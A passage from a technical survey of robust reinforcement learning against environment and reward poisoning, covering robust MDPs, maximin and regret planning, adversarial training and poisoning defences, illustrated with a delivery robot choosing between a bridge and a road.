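An owner who cannot tell whether a model of the task is poisoned may still be able to say how wrong it could be. The agent can then plan for the most harmful version within those limits. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) worked out how to do this for MDPs. In place of one set of transition probabilities, the agent has an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics it treats as possible. A task with such a set is a robust MDP. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst dynamics in the set:

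V_rob(π) = min V(π, P), over all P in the set

The agent looks for the policy with the highest robust value. This rule, called maximin, does not depend on how likely each version of the dynamics is.

### The robust Bellman equation

Most uncertainty sets are built around a nominal model, usually the agent's own estimate or its training simulator. A common choice allows the next-state probabilities for each state and action to differ from the nominal ones by a total variation distance of at most ρ. This distance is the amount of probability shifted between next states, which is half the quantity that the attackers' budgets limit.

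If the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, the best robust value satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · min Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over the next-state distributions P that the set allows for s and a. The minimum is the only change from the ordinary Bellman equation. With total variation it is easy to compute: take up to ρ of the probability away from the best next states and give it to the worst one. If the nominal model has the bridge open with probability 0.8 and ρ is 0.4, the bridge's robust value is 0.4, and the robot takes the road.

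Much of the ordinary theory carries over. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) lists the standard results: each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and some optimal policy picks a single fixed action in every state.

Small shifts can do great harm in long tasks, because the worst case applies at every step. Suppose a task pays 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so that it is worth 100. An adversary who can move just 0.01 of the probability at each step to a dead end with no reward cuts this to about 50. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give a general bound. If every next-state distribution is off by at most δ in total variation, the value of any policy is off by at most

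γ · δ · Vₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)

where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. In this example the bound is 99, so it rules out almost nothing.

### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation relies on an assumption called rectangularity. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the dynamics for one state and action place no restriction on the dynamics for any other. The equation can give the wrong answer when the same unknown quantity affects several states.

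For example, suppose a ferry leaves from the north pier with unknown probability q and otherwise from the south pier. A dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which pier the robot goes to, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if it catches the ferry. It catches the ferry with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. But the robust Bellman equation uses the worst case for each pier separately, which is q = 0 at the north pier and q = 1 at the south pier, so both piers get a value of 0. A robot that planned this way would turn down the trip for a guaranteed reward of 0.1.

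A planner could instead keep the link between the piers and search for the true worst case, but this is intractable in general. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 result by Wiesemann and colleagues that robust MDPs without rectangularity can be NP-hard. The best policy may also depend on the agent's whole history, because an early outcome can reveal something about a quantity that matters again later. Rectangularity avoids both problems by enlarging the set of possible dynamics, which makes the plan more pessimistic.

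A weaker version, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the actions within a state share an unknown quantity. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that efficient planning is still possible. In one of his examples, two actions lead to a good state with probabilities p and 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always picks the same action might never reach the good state. An agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches it half the time for every p. Under (s, a)-rectangularity the coin toss would not help, because the adversary could set both probabilities to 0.

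Grand-Clément relates the two versions to two types of game. For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the dynamics. For an s-rectangular set, the two choose at the same time, so the agent can benefit from randomizing its actions.

### Maximin with a poisoned model

Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.8, but an attacker has made this probability appear to be 0.4. The robot's owner suspects tampering and allows for a shift of up to 0.4 in either direction, so the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.8. This range includes the actual value of 0.8, so the owner's assumption is correct.

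Under maximin, the robot takes the road, as the attacker wants, because the bridge's worst value is 0 and the road's is 0.5. Widening the set of possible dynamics would not help, since it cannot raise the bridge's worst value. The robot gets the 0.5 that maximin guaranteed, but it gives up 0.3 on every trip by avoiding the bridge. Pessimistic planning therefore does not protect against an attacker who wants to keep an agent away from a good action.

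The alternative is to minimise the largest regret. For each possible environment, the robot compares its expected reward with that of the best policy there. Let x be the probability that it takes the bridge. The regret is largest at one of the two ends of the range:

- If the bridge is worth 0, the robot should have taken the road, and its regret is 0.5x.
- If the bridge is worth 0.8, the robot should have taken the bridge, and its regret is 0.3(1 − x).

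These both equal 0.1875 at x = 0.375, so the robot takes the bridge on three trips in eight, and its average loss under the attack falls from 0.3 to 0.1875. This gain depends on randomising. If the robot had to commit to one route, its largest regret would be 0.3 for the road and 0.5 for the bridge, so it would take the road again.

Maximin does better against the opposite attack. Suppose the true probability that the bridge is open is 0.3, but the attacker makes it look like 0.7. With the same allowance, the bridge's worst-case value is 0.3, so maximin takes the road. A robot that trusted the model would take the bridge and lose 0.2 per trip. Because the bridge could also be worth 1, minimising the largest regret means taking it with probability x = 0.714, which loses 0.143 per trip.

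The table gives the average loss per trip for both attacks and for an unaltered model. The owner allows for a shift of 0.4 in every case.

| Bridge's true probability | Probability in the model | Trusting the model | Maximin | Smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Neither rule is better in every row of the table. Maximin protects the robot from a bad bridge that looks good, but it also makes the robot avoid a good bridge when there is no attack. Minimising regret spreads the loss more evenly, but it is harder in longer tasks because regret is measured against the best policy for each environment as a whole. The problem therefore doesn't separate state by state, as it does in the robust Bellman equation. The same choice between rules arises when the agent is unsure of the true rewards,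 and infra-Bayesian agents also use a form of maximin.

### Attacks at deployment

Maximin fits more naturally when the attacker acts after training and changes the actual dynamics. If a saboteur can lower the bridge's success probability from 0.8 to 0.4 whenever the robot heads for it, the bridge's true value is only 0.4 and the road is the right choice.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this situation as a game. Their attacker can interfere at four points in each step, by changing:

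1. the environment's state
2. the agent's observation of the state
3. the action that the environment receives
4. the reward that the agent receives

At each point, a list of feasible manipulations limits the attacker, for example to changes that would not arouse suspicion.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is itself an MDP. Its state records what has happened in the current step, its actions are the feasible manipulations, and its reward can be the negative of the victim's reward or one point each time the victim takes a target action. Each step of the original task becomes four steps, so a discount factor of γ becomes γ^(1/4). If there are finitely many possible rewards, this MDP is only polynomially larger than the original task. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can therefore compute the best attack with a standard planning method. An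 attacker who knows neither can learn it with ordinary reinforcement learning, by interfering with the victim and observing the results.

The defender has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will respond to it as harmfully as possible. McMahan and colleagues reject defences designed for one known attack, because the attacker can switch to another. An attacker could also lie about its method to trick the defender into choosing a bad policy.

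How hard it is to find the best defence depends mostly on whether the attacker can falsify observations. If it can, the victim no longer knows which state it is in, and even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard to compute. If it cannot, the victim can work backwards from the last step. For an attacker who only replaces actions and wants to minimise the victim's reward, the calculation at each step h is

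V_h(s) = maxₐ min [ R(s, a†) + Σ P(s′ | s, a†) V_{h+1}(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over the actions a† that the attacker can substitute for a. This has the same form as the robust Bellman equation, with the attacker's feasible substitutions as the uncertainty set. The attacker sees the victim's action before replacing it, so randomising doesn't help the victim here.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid, where the victim had 20 steps to cross from one corner to another while avoiding lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and bottom left. Without an attack, the best policy earned 3. Under the best attacks, the same policy earned −100 when the attacker falsified observations, 0 when it changed the state, and −160 when it replaced actions. Changing the state did the least damage because the victim left the lava immediately.

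The defended policy went between the two unsafe areas and still earned 3 under the strongest attack. It gave up no reward because an equally short safe route existed, whereas in the two-route example the robot can avoid the saboteur only by giving up 0.3 on days without sabotage. McMahan and colleagues add that if the attacker is too powerful, there may be no good enough defence, so the victim also needs better detection to limit the feasible manipulations.

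### Environments that someone reconfigures

An attacker may also alter the environment during training and restore it before deployment. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Lu, Lai and Xu propose that the attacker choose the false dynamics at random. In one of their examples, a country expects a drone attack. The enemy first sends probing drones to learn whether the country has air defences, and the country can switch them on or off for these probes.

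Suppose the bridge's true probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1. During training, the attacker tosses a coin to decide which of the two the bridge will imitate, regardless of the true value. The robot's records then contain no information about the real bridge, even if the robot knows the attacker's method. Any valid uncertainty set would therefore have to contain both probabilities, however much data the robot had. Always taking the road gives an average regret of 0.15 per trip, always taking the bridge gives 0.2, and no other policy does better than 0.15. Lu, Lai and Xu prove a lower bound on the victim's regret based on how much information the attack lets through.

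In the 2026 work by Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, the agent itself reconfigures the environment to increase its own reward, and there is no attacker, despite the title. *Learn to Change the World* (2025), by the same group, gives the example of a robot that places stepping stones in a fast river before crossing. At the upper level of the two-level model, the state is the current transition dynamics, the action is a change to them, and the reward is the value of the best policy under the new dynamics minus the cost of the change. An attacker could use the same structure to reduce the agent's value by reversing the sign of the value term. This would resemble attacks that treat a victim's learning as a control problem. The published experiment moves the target of a simulated robot arm to make it easier to reach, so it provides no evidence about attacks.

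### Training against an adversary

Robust planning requires a table of states and a way to compute the worst case in each. For larger tasks, engineers often train a second agent to supply the worst case. The idea has roots in control theory, and Pinto and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their adversary applies forces to a simulated robot and gains whatever reward the robot loses. The two agents take turns learning, each while the other's policy stays fixed.

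Later versions differ mainly in what the adversary controls and how it is limited. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), the agent chooses a patient's treatment each month, and the adversary picks one of 32 models of how the patient will respond. Training updates the adversary four times for each update of the treatment policy. The adversary picks before seeing the treatment, so it cannot tailor the dynamics to it. Its pick takes effect only with a set probability ρ, and otherwise the patient follows a model drawn at random. Lowering ρ shifts training from the worst case towards an average over the 32 models.

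An adversary that is too strong can ruin the training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. Out in the open, an agent can recover from a strong disturbance. On the bridge, the same disturbance makes crossing almost impossible, so the agent gets no reward to learn from. A weak adversary avoids this problem but teaches the agent little. Schott and colleagues therefore vary the strength from state to state. After an attack, the best achievable value of an action must still be at least

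worst-case value + α · (clean value − worst-case value)

with α between 0 and 1. In the two-route example, an adversary who can shift the bridge's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 must leave it worth at least 0.4 + 0.4α. The robot learns to take the road if α is below 0.25 and the bridge if α is higher.

In one grid world with a large uncertainty set, ordinary robust planning made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 the agent reached the goal. For larger tasks, a neural network estimates how much reward the agent can still earn at each attack strength. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produced agents that withstood a wide range of disturbances without losing performance in the undisturbed environment. These agents did better than ones trained with a fixed or random attack strength.

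Kim and Sreenath have a different objection to trained adversaries, which is that they only ever try a finite number of disturbances. The worst case may lie between those, and training can be unstable or make the agent too cautious. Their method, RAPO, measures the size of the uncertainty set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For such a set, the worst case has a known form. It multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by

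e^(−η · V(s′))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Bad next states become more likely, and a single number, η, sets by how much. The search over all possible distributions becomes a search for the right η, which a small network learns to predict for each situation.

For the clean bridge, η = 1.39 multiplies the probability of "open" by a quarter and leaves "closed" unchanged. After rescaling, both probabilities are 0.5, and the bridge is worth the same as the road. The divergence between this bridge and the nominal one is 0.22, so a robot trained with an allowance above 0.22 will choose the road.

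RAPO also trains on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, and samples more often from those where the current policy does badly. Domain randomisation, a common method, gives every simulator equal weight. Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods on unfamiliar dynamics and kept its performance on familiar ones.

Several of these methods address the loss of performance that robustness causes in clean conditions. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) observe that defences built for the worst case often perform worse when attacks are weak or absent. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) discusses a theoretical result that a policy can be both optimal and robust, and examines why training seldom finds one. It reports that standard training tends to settle on policies that do well in clean conditions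 but are vulnerable to attack. Better training might close that gap. But when an attacker can change the dynamics, the conflict may lie in the task itself. No training method can give the delivery robot 0.8 on ordinary days and also guarantee it 0.5 when a saboteur may be at the bridge.

### Learning a robust policy by interaction

An agent may have to learn the nominal model by trial and error before it can plan around it. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this can be impossible, even if nobody tampers with the training, because the agent needs to prepare for states that it may never see.

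Suppose the delivery robot trains in a place where its bridge never closes. It has no way to learn which of two detours it should take if the bridge does close. Lu, Zhong and colleagues use a task of this kind in their proof. The task lasts three steps and has a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives a reward of 0. The agent starts in the good state and never leaves it during training. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

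In the worst case, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. Choosing the wrong action there lowers its value by p − q. With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a wrong guess reduces the robust value by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. An agent that can only guess is wrong half the time, so it loses an average of 0.02 per episode, or 20 over 1,000 episodes. More training doesn't help, because the agent spends every episode in the good state.

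This loss is a robust regret, which compares policies by their worst-case values:

Robust regret(K) = Σₖ [ V⋆_rob − V_rob(πₖ) ]

The agent earns full reward in every training episode, and the regret measures how unprepared it remains for other environments. Lu, Zhong and colleagues extend the example to longer tasks and show that every learning algorithm has a robust regret of at least order ρHK on some task, where H is the number of steps per episode. They call this problem support shift because the worst-case dynamics reach states outside the range, or "support", of the training dynamics.

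Even if the bad state can occur in training, an agent that reaches it with probability 2^(−H) needs exponentially many episodes to learn what to do there. Lu, Zhong and colleagues found an error in a 2022 proof by Dong and colleagues, who had claimed regret of order √K for tasks where every state can occur in training. The exponential requirement disappears if the agent can query a simulator from any state or has a dataset that covers the relevant states well.

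An agent that can only interact needs some other assumption. Lu, Zhong and colleagues assume that the worst state has a robust value of exactly 0. The adversary can then do no more harm with its ρ of probability than send the agent to that state, where the agent's decisions no longer matter. In this case, the worst-case value of the next state is equal to

(1 − ρ) · [ worst case over dynamics that multiply no probability by more than 1 / (1 − ρ) ]

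A next state with probability 0 in training also has probability 0 in the bracket, so the agent needs to learn only about states it can reach. For the clean bridge with ρ = 0.4, the probability of "closed" can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.333, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4, the same as before.

The assumption holds in any task with a failure state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave, such as a robot that has broken down, but not in tasks where the agent can always recover some reward. A designer could add a failure state to the model, but the adversary could then send the agent there, which makes the problem more pessimistic. Another option is to limit how much any transition probability in the uncertainty set can be multiplied, which excludes unseen states from the start. That set is suitable only if the owner is sure that deployment will bring no new kinds of event.

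Under this assumption, Lu, Zhong and colleagues' algorithm achieves robust regret of order √K. After each episode, it re-estimates the training dynamics from transition counts and plans for the worst way deployment could differ from them within the uncertainty set. It also adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, which makes its value estimates optimistic where data are scarce. An attacker who poisons training would mislead the algorithm, because it would then build its uncertainty set around the poisoned model.

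To get within ε of the best robust value, the algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · H² · |S| · |A| / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 steps and ρ = 0.1, this is about a tenth of the number for an ordinary task with ρ = 0. A stronger adversary makes learning faster because it can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere. The values of different states can then differ by at most 1/ρ, and the agent has less to gain from telling them apart.

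Farhat and colleagues extended the analysis to several agents that learn at once, each with its own uncertainty set. Support shift again forces regret to grow in proportion to K. Even without support shift, regret must grow at least as fast as √(K · N), where N is the number of combinations of the agents' actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, which multiplies this bound by 32. Farhat and colleagues also give an algorithm with regret guarantees for sets based on total variation and on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence exclude next states that have probability 0 in training, because including one would make the divergence infinite.

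The July 2026 revision of Lu, Zhong and colleagues' paper covers games against an opponent whose choices the learner doesn't control. Under a similar assumption about the worst state, the learner's regret is still of order √K. The revision also applies the single-agent method to inventory control, where a firm trains on past or simulated demand and wants an ordering policy that still works if demand changes. The revision groups all emergencies, such as an excessive backlog, into one failure state with no exit, so the assumption holds. The number of training episodes the firm needs grows in proportion to its largest possible order and to the sum of its storage capacity and backlog limit.

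## Working back from poisoned feedback to the true environment

Worst-case planning requires someone to decide in advance how wrong the model could be. Against some attackers, an agent can work this out from the poisoned rewards, because an attacker who makes no unnecessary changes leaves a recognisable pattern. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this pattern to defend a planning agent that has the correct transition probabilities but falsified rewards. The agent also knows what the attacker minimised, which in the main version is the sum of the squared changes to the rewards.

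### The near-ties that a minimal attack leaves

Suppose the attacker wants the delivery robot to prefer the road by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change, measured this way, raises the road's reward from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the bridge's from 0.8 to 0.6. An attacker making the smallest change stops on reaching the margin, so any action whose reward it lowered ends up exactly 0.1 behind the road. The bridge is exactly 0.1 behind, so its reward may have been lowered.

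The robot can now list the true rewards that would have led to the ones it sees. They are 0.7 − α for the road and 0.6 + α for the bridge, where α is zero or any positive number. The actual value of α is 0.2, but the robot doesn't know this. In a larger task, the target policy is simply the best policy under the poisoned rewards, and the plausible true rewards are

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · [ ψ(neighbour) − ψ(π†) ]

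Here ψ lists the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. The sum runs over the suspect pairs (s, a), where the neighbour policy that takes action a in state s performs worse than the target policy by exactly the margin.

The agent then maximises its worst-case value over these rewards. If the robot takes the bridge with probability x, its value is

(1 − x)(0.7 − α) + x(0.6 + α) = 0.7 − 0.1x + α(2x − 1)

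When x is below 0.5, a large α can make this value arbitrarily low. When x is 0.5 or more, increasing α cannot lower the value, and the highest guarantee is 0.65, at x = 0.5. The robot therefore tosses a coin to choose between the road and the bridge, which cuts its loss from 0.3 per trip to 0.15. In the earlier example, the robot stayed on the road under maximin because the bridge could be worth nothing while the road was still worth 0.5. Here, a lower value for the road implies a higher value for the bridge.

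For larger tasks, the defence is a linear program:

maximise ψ · R̂, subject to ψ · [ ψ(neighbour) − ψ(π†) ] ≥ 0 for every suspect pair

The constraint ensures that the chosen policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The owner can calculate this guaranteed minimum without seeing any true rewards. For a chain of 100 states, the calculation took 1.8 seconds.

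The guarantee does not mean that the defence always beats the attacker's policy. The original version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), compares the two. If actions do not affect which state comes next, the defence loses at most

max { |S|ε, ½ · (loss of the target policy) + (|S| − ½)ε }

relative to the optimal policy. No defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. If actions do affect the next state, the defence can sometimes lose more than the target policy would.

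### A chain with four states

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the method on the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used for their attacks. The agent starts in s0, and the attacker wants it to always move right. The margin is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

| State | True reward, either action | Poisoned reward, left | Poisoned reward, right | Optimal action | Defended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
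| s0 | −2.5 | −2.50 | −2.50 | Right | Right |
| s1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Right | Right |
| s2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.61 | Left | Left with probability 0.94 |
| s3 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.19 | Left | Right |

The optimal policy moves back and forth between s1 and s2, where the rewards are good. The attacker's target policy ends up in s3 and mostly stays there. Under the poisoned rewards, changing the target policy to move left in s2 lowers its score by 0.1. Every other single change of action lowers the score by more, so moving left in s2 is the only suspect action.

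One suspect leaves only one way to undo the attack. For each unit of α, the reward rises by 0.30 for moving right in s1 and by 0.35 for moving left in s2. It falls by 0.09 for moving right in s2 and by 0.56 for moving right in s3. Setting α to about 1.23 recovers the true rewards in the table, but the agent cannot tell that this value is right.

The true scores are 0.34 for the optimal policy, −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.03 for the defended agent, so the defence cuts the loss relative to the optimal policy from 0.76 to 0.31. The defended agent moves left in s2 with probability 0.94, which cancels the effects of α, so it scores 0.03 whatever α is. The optimal policy guarantees only −0.03. If nobody had tampered with the rewards, moving left in s3 would give a reward of −0.50 and moving right would give 0.19. A planner that maximises its worst-case score accepts 0.03 instead of 0.34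 to protect against that possibility.

### What the agent has to know about the attacker

The agent rarely knows the margin, so Banihashem and colleagues let it set an upper limit instead. The agent finds the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbour, and treats that gap as the margin if it is within the limit. If an attacker has altered the rewards and the limit is high enough, the agent arrives at the same policy as if it had known the margin.

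The limit is hard to choose. If it is 0.3 or more, the robot tosses a coin even when its rewards are genuine, because someone might have made the bridge look better than the road. It then loses 0.15 per trip on average. A limit of 0.2 avoids that loss, but an attacker can then make the road look worth 0.8 and the bridge 0.5. This margin of 0.3 is above the limit, so the robot takes the road and loses the full 0.3. The attacker has to change each reward by 0.3 instead of 0.2 to do this.

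The agent also needs to know how the attacker measures cost. If the cost could be anything, no guarantee is possible. The same is true in some tasks if the attacker minimises only the largest single change, the measure that Rakhsha and colleagues use for attacks on a planner. If the agent knows only that the cost is some other standard norm, it can still avoid the target actions. The resulting policy is worth at least as much as it appears to be, but finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard.

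Small departures from the minimal attack can also mislead the agent. In another of the paper's examples, the agent makes a single choice among seven actions, and the attacker wants it to choose one worth 3. The attacker raises that action's reward to 8 and lowers the rewards of two better actions, worth 10 and 9, to 7 each. The defended agent picks among these three at random and earns an average true reward of 7.3. If the attacker instead lowered the best action's reward to 6.9, that action would no longer be tied for second place. The agent would then choose between the other two and earn an average of 6, although it would have calculated a guarantee of 7.5.

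Banihashem and colleagues tested random noise rather than deliberate tricks of this kind. On two tasks with 9 and 18 states, the defence still did better than no defence, but noise added after the attack made the defence less effective by hiding some near-ties. Accepting looser ties helped when rewards were noisy but could wrongly flag actions when there was no noise.

This defence relies on clean transition probabilities, rather than clean rewards, and on the assumption that the attacker changes the rewards exactly as sparingly as the agent believes.

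### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows about the defence can vary the margin. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a repeated game. Each round has a new set of true rewards. The attacker picks a margin and the defender guesses it. The defender then sees the poisoned rewards and uses its guess to compute a policy. After that, the attacker sees the policy and the defender's strategy, and the defender learns how well the policy scored under the true rewards.

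That score is the clean information. The defender uses it to run Exp3, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs an adversary may control. Guesses that have scored well become more likely. With D possible guesses, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(T · D · log D)

This regret compares the defender with one that always makes the best single guess, not with the optimal policy. Even the best guess can leave a loss in every round, such as the 0.15 the robot loses by tossing a coin, so a defender with low regret can still have that loss.

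In Nika and colleagues' game, a defender who can see true scores still needs the poisoned rewards. If the delivery robot's true rewards never changed, it could ignore the log and learn from the scores that the bridge is better. But in this game the true rewards may change every round, so the defender can't work out the current ones from past scores, and the poisoned rewards are the only advance information about them. Nika and colleagues prove that a defender who ignores the poisoned rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to T, even with no attacker. Regret can grow at the same rate if the defender doesn't know the form of the attack and the attacker switches between two forms. In that case, regret is measured against a benchmark that is hard to match because it uses knowledge of which form the attacker is using.

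In the navigation task with nine states, Exp3 chose among 20 guesses. A version that learned only from past scores chose among all 512 policies and took far longer to improve. Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew steadily for an agent with no defence and one that always guessed 0.5.

Even if the defender sees every true reward and the attacker's strategy after each round, regret must still grow as √T when an adversary chooses the true rewards. When the rewards come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm can use this information to reduce regret to order log T against a fixed margin, and to order T^(1/4) or T^(1/3) against attackers who keep learning, depending on how they learn.

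### Recovering from poisoned dynamics

These methods assume that the transition probabilities are correct. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) deals with attackers who physically alter the training environment, for example by changing the terrain. The agent repairs its policy just before deployment using a model that it shares with other agents, without trying to infer what the attacker did.

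The agents might be a fleet of vehicles connected to one server. Their environments must work in the same way but can differ in settings such as friction or slope. In each round of training, every agent starts from the server's model of the dynamics, adjusts it to some of its own records and measures the error on others. The server then changes the shared starting point, θ, to

minimise the average over agents of error( θ − η · gradient of that agent's error )

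where η is the step size. The server thus looks for a model that becomes accurate after a small adjustment, even if it is not accurate for any one environment beforehand. This is a form of meta-learning.

A poisoned agent downloads the model, collects about two episodes of experience in the deployment environment, and adjusts the model to fit that experience. It then uses simulated experience from the adjusted model to correct its value estimates or to replan at each step.

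Xu and colleagues tested this with 10 agents in a hilly grid world. When the attacker had poisoned one agent's environment, that agent recovered after two episodes, but an agent that had only its own model did not recover. A simpler server that averaged the agents' models also worked with one poisoned environment, but it did somewhat worse when half the environments were poisoned and failed when all of them were. The meta-learned model still worked when all were poisoned, though it performed slightly worse. The researchers compared their method with reduced versions of itself because they found no earlier method of this kind. In the thesis *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) reports that the mechanism works against both of the group's dynamics attacks.

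Xu and colleagues assume that the server and its connections are secure, so nobody can send the server forged results. The poisoned agents' records may come from an altered environment, but they are accurate for that environment. The agent gets its clean information from the two episodes at deployment, and the shared model only reduces how much it needs.

Two episodes will not always be enough. An episode in the grid world contains several moves that each give some information about the terrain, whereas two trips by the delivery robot give only two observations of the bridge. The bridge will be open on both days 64% of the time if its true probability of being open is 0.8, and 16% of the time if it is 0.4. The robot would need more trips to be confident, and the method would fail if an attacker could still interfere with those trips.

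### Learners trained on corrupted rewards

Some neural network agents keep adapting after training without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. They read a record of their recent actions and rewards and choose the next action from it. An attacker can mislead such an agent by falsifying rewards in the record, even if its training was clean.

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train the network alongside attackers to prepare it for this. They sample 200 tasks and give each its own attacker, which learns to falsify rewards as harmfully as possible. The network sees the corrupted record and learns to predict the true task's best action, which the researchers supply. In their main tests, the attacker can alter each reward with probability 0.4.

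The simplest tasks offer five options with noisy rewards and last 500 steps. Choosing at random gives a regret of about 167. The table shows each learner's average regret against an attacker trained specifically to harm it, under random changes, and with no attack. The researchers tuned the two robust baselines to perform as well as possible.

| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random changes | No attack |
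|---|---|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same network without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the harm from trained attackers, including ones trained against other learners. It did not help against random changes, where the network came last by a small margin.

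These attackers always shift an option's reward in the same way. A stronger attacker that adapted to the history raised the network's regret to 88.1, about the same as robust UCB's 85.1. Training the network against adaptive attackers reduced its regret to 37.1, but raised it from 22.8 to 38.0 against fixed attackers and from 13.8 to 21.3 with no attack.

In a grid world with two goals, adversarial training raised the network's total reward under attack from 143.5 to 242.2. Each version faced an attacker trained against it. Adversarial training also lowered the network's reward without an attack, from 306.8 to 267.4. Natural policy gradient, a conventional learner, earned 228.9 under attack, but it first needed to practice for 100 episodes on each task.

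The network gets clean information during both training and use. Training provides unpoisoned tasks and correct answers. When the researchers replaced 30% of those answers with the second-best option, regret on the five-option tasks rose from 24.2 to 41.2. During use, about 60% of the rewards are genuine, and a large shift in the rest can be easy to recognise when ordinary noise is small.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the network also learns which tasks are plausible and discounts records that do not fit. For example, a delivery robot might train only on bridges open at least 70% of the time, then receive records of a bridge open on only 40% of days. Discounting those records would help if an attacker had altered them, but would hurt if the bridge really were open that rarely. Without trusted data or a reliable assumption about the attacker, the robot cannot tell these cases apart.

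### Averaging over several environments

Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose to get clean information from other training environments. The agent trains in several environments, averages its value estimates across them and chooses the action with the highest average. It also raises an alarm if the variance of the rewards across environments is too high relative to the variance expected without an attack.

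The method assumes that the attacker cannot poison every environment. Suppose the robot trains on five copies of the two-route task, with rewards between 0 and 1. If an attacker makes the bridge look worthless in one copy, the bridge's average reward falls to 0.64, and the robot still takes it. If the attacker does this in two copies, the average falls to 0.48, and the robot switches to the road even though the other three copies are correct. The bridge's median reward would still be 0.8, its true value.

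The variance test might catch this attack, because the copies now disagree. It would miss an attacker who lowered the bridge's value to 0.4 in all five copies, since the variance across them would not change. The owner also has to know the expected variance of the clean rewards, which requires some trusted information about them. Bouhaddi and Adi's introduction refers to experimental results, but the paper contains none, and its conclusion leaves experiments to future work.

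## Bayesian inference over candidate environments

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each candidate environment, updates the probabilities as data arrives, and uses them to choose its actions. Worst-case planning does not account for how likely each environment is. If the agent's owner suspects an attack, the candidates can include poisoned environments.

### Learning by updating a prior

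The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over candidate MDPs. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that observation under the candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated distribution is the posterior.

For the delivery robot, each candidate environment is a possible value for the probability that the bridge is open. If the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and finds the bridge open on m of n attempts to cross, its posterior mean is (m + 1)/(n + 2). If the bridge was open on 8 of 10 attempts, the posterior mean is 0.75.

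The simplest way to use a posterior is to take the action with the highest expected value, but an agent that does this can stop learning too early. If the robot's first crossing fails, its posterior mean falls to 1/3, so it takes the road and never learns more about the bridge. If the true probability of a successful crossing is 0.8, this happens to one robot in five. The agent could avoid the problem by calculating how much each observation would help its later decisions, but that is intractable in most tasks.

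Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a solution that requires less computation. The agent draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. After a failed first crossing, the robot still takes the bridge a quarter of the time. After 8 successes in 10 crossings, it takes the bridge 97% of the time.

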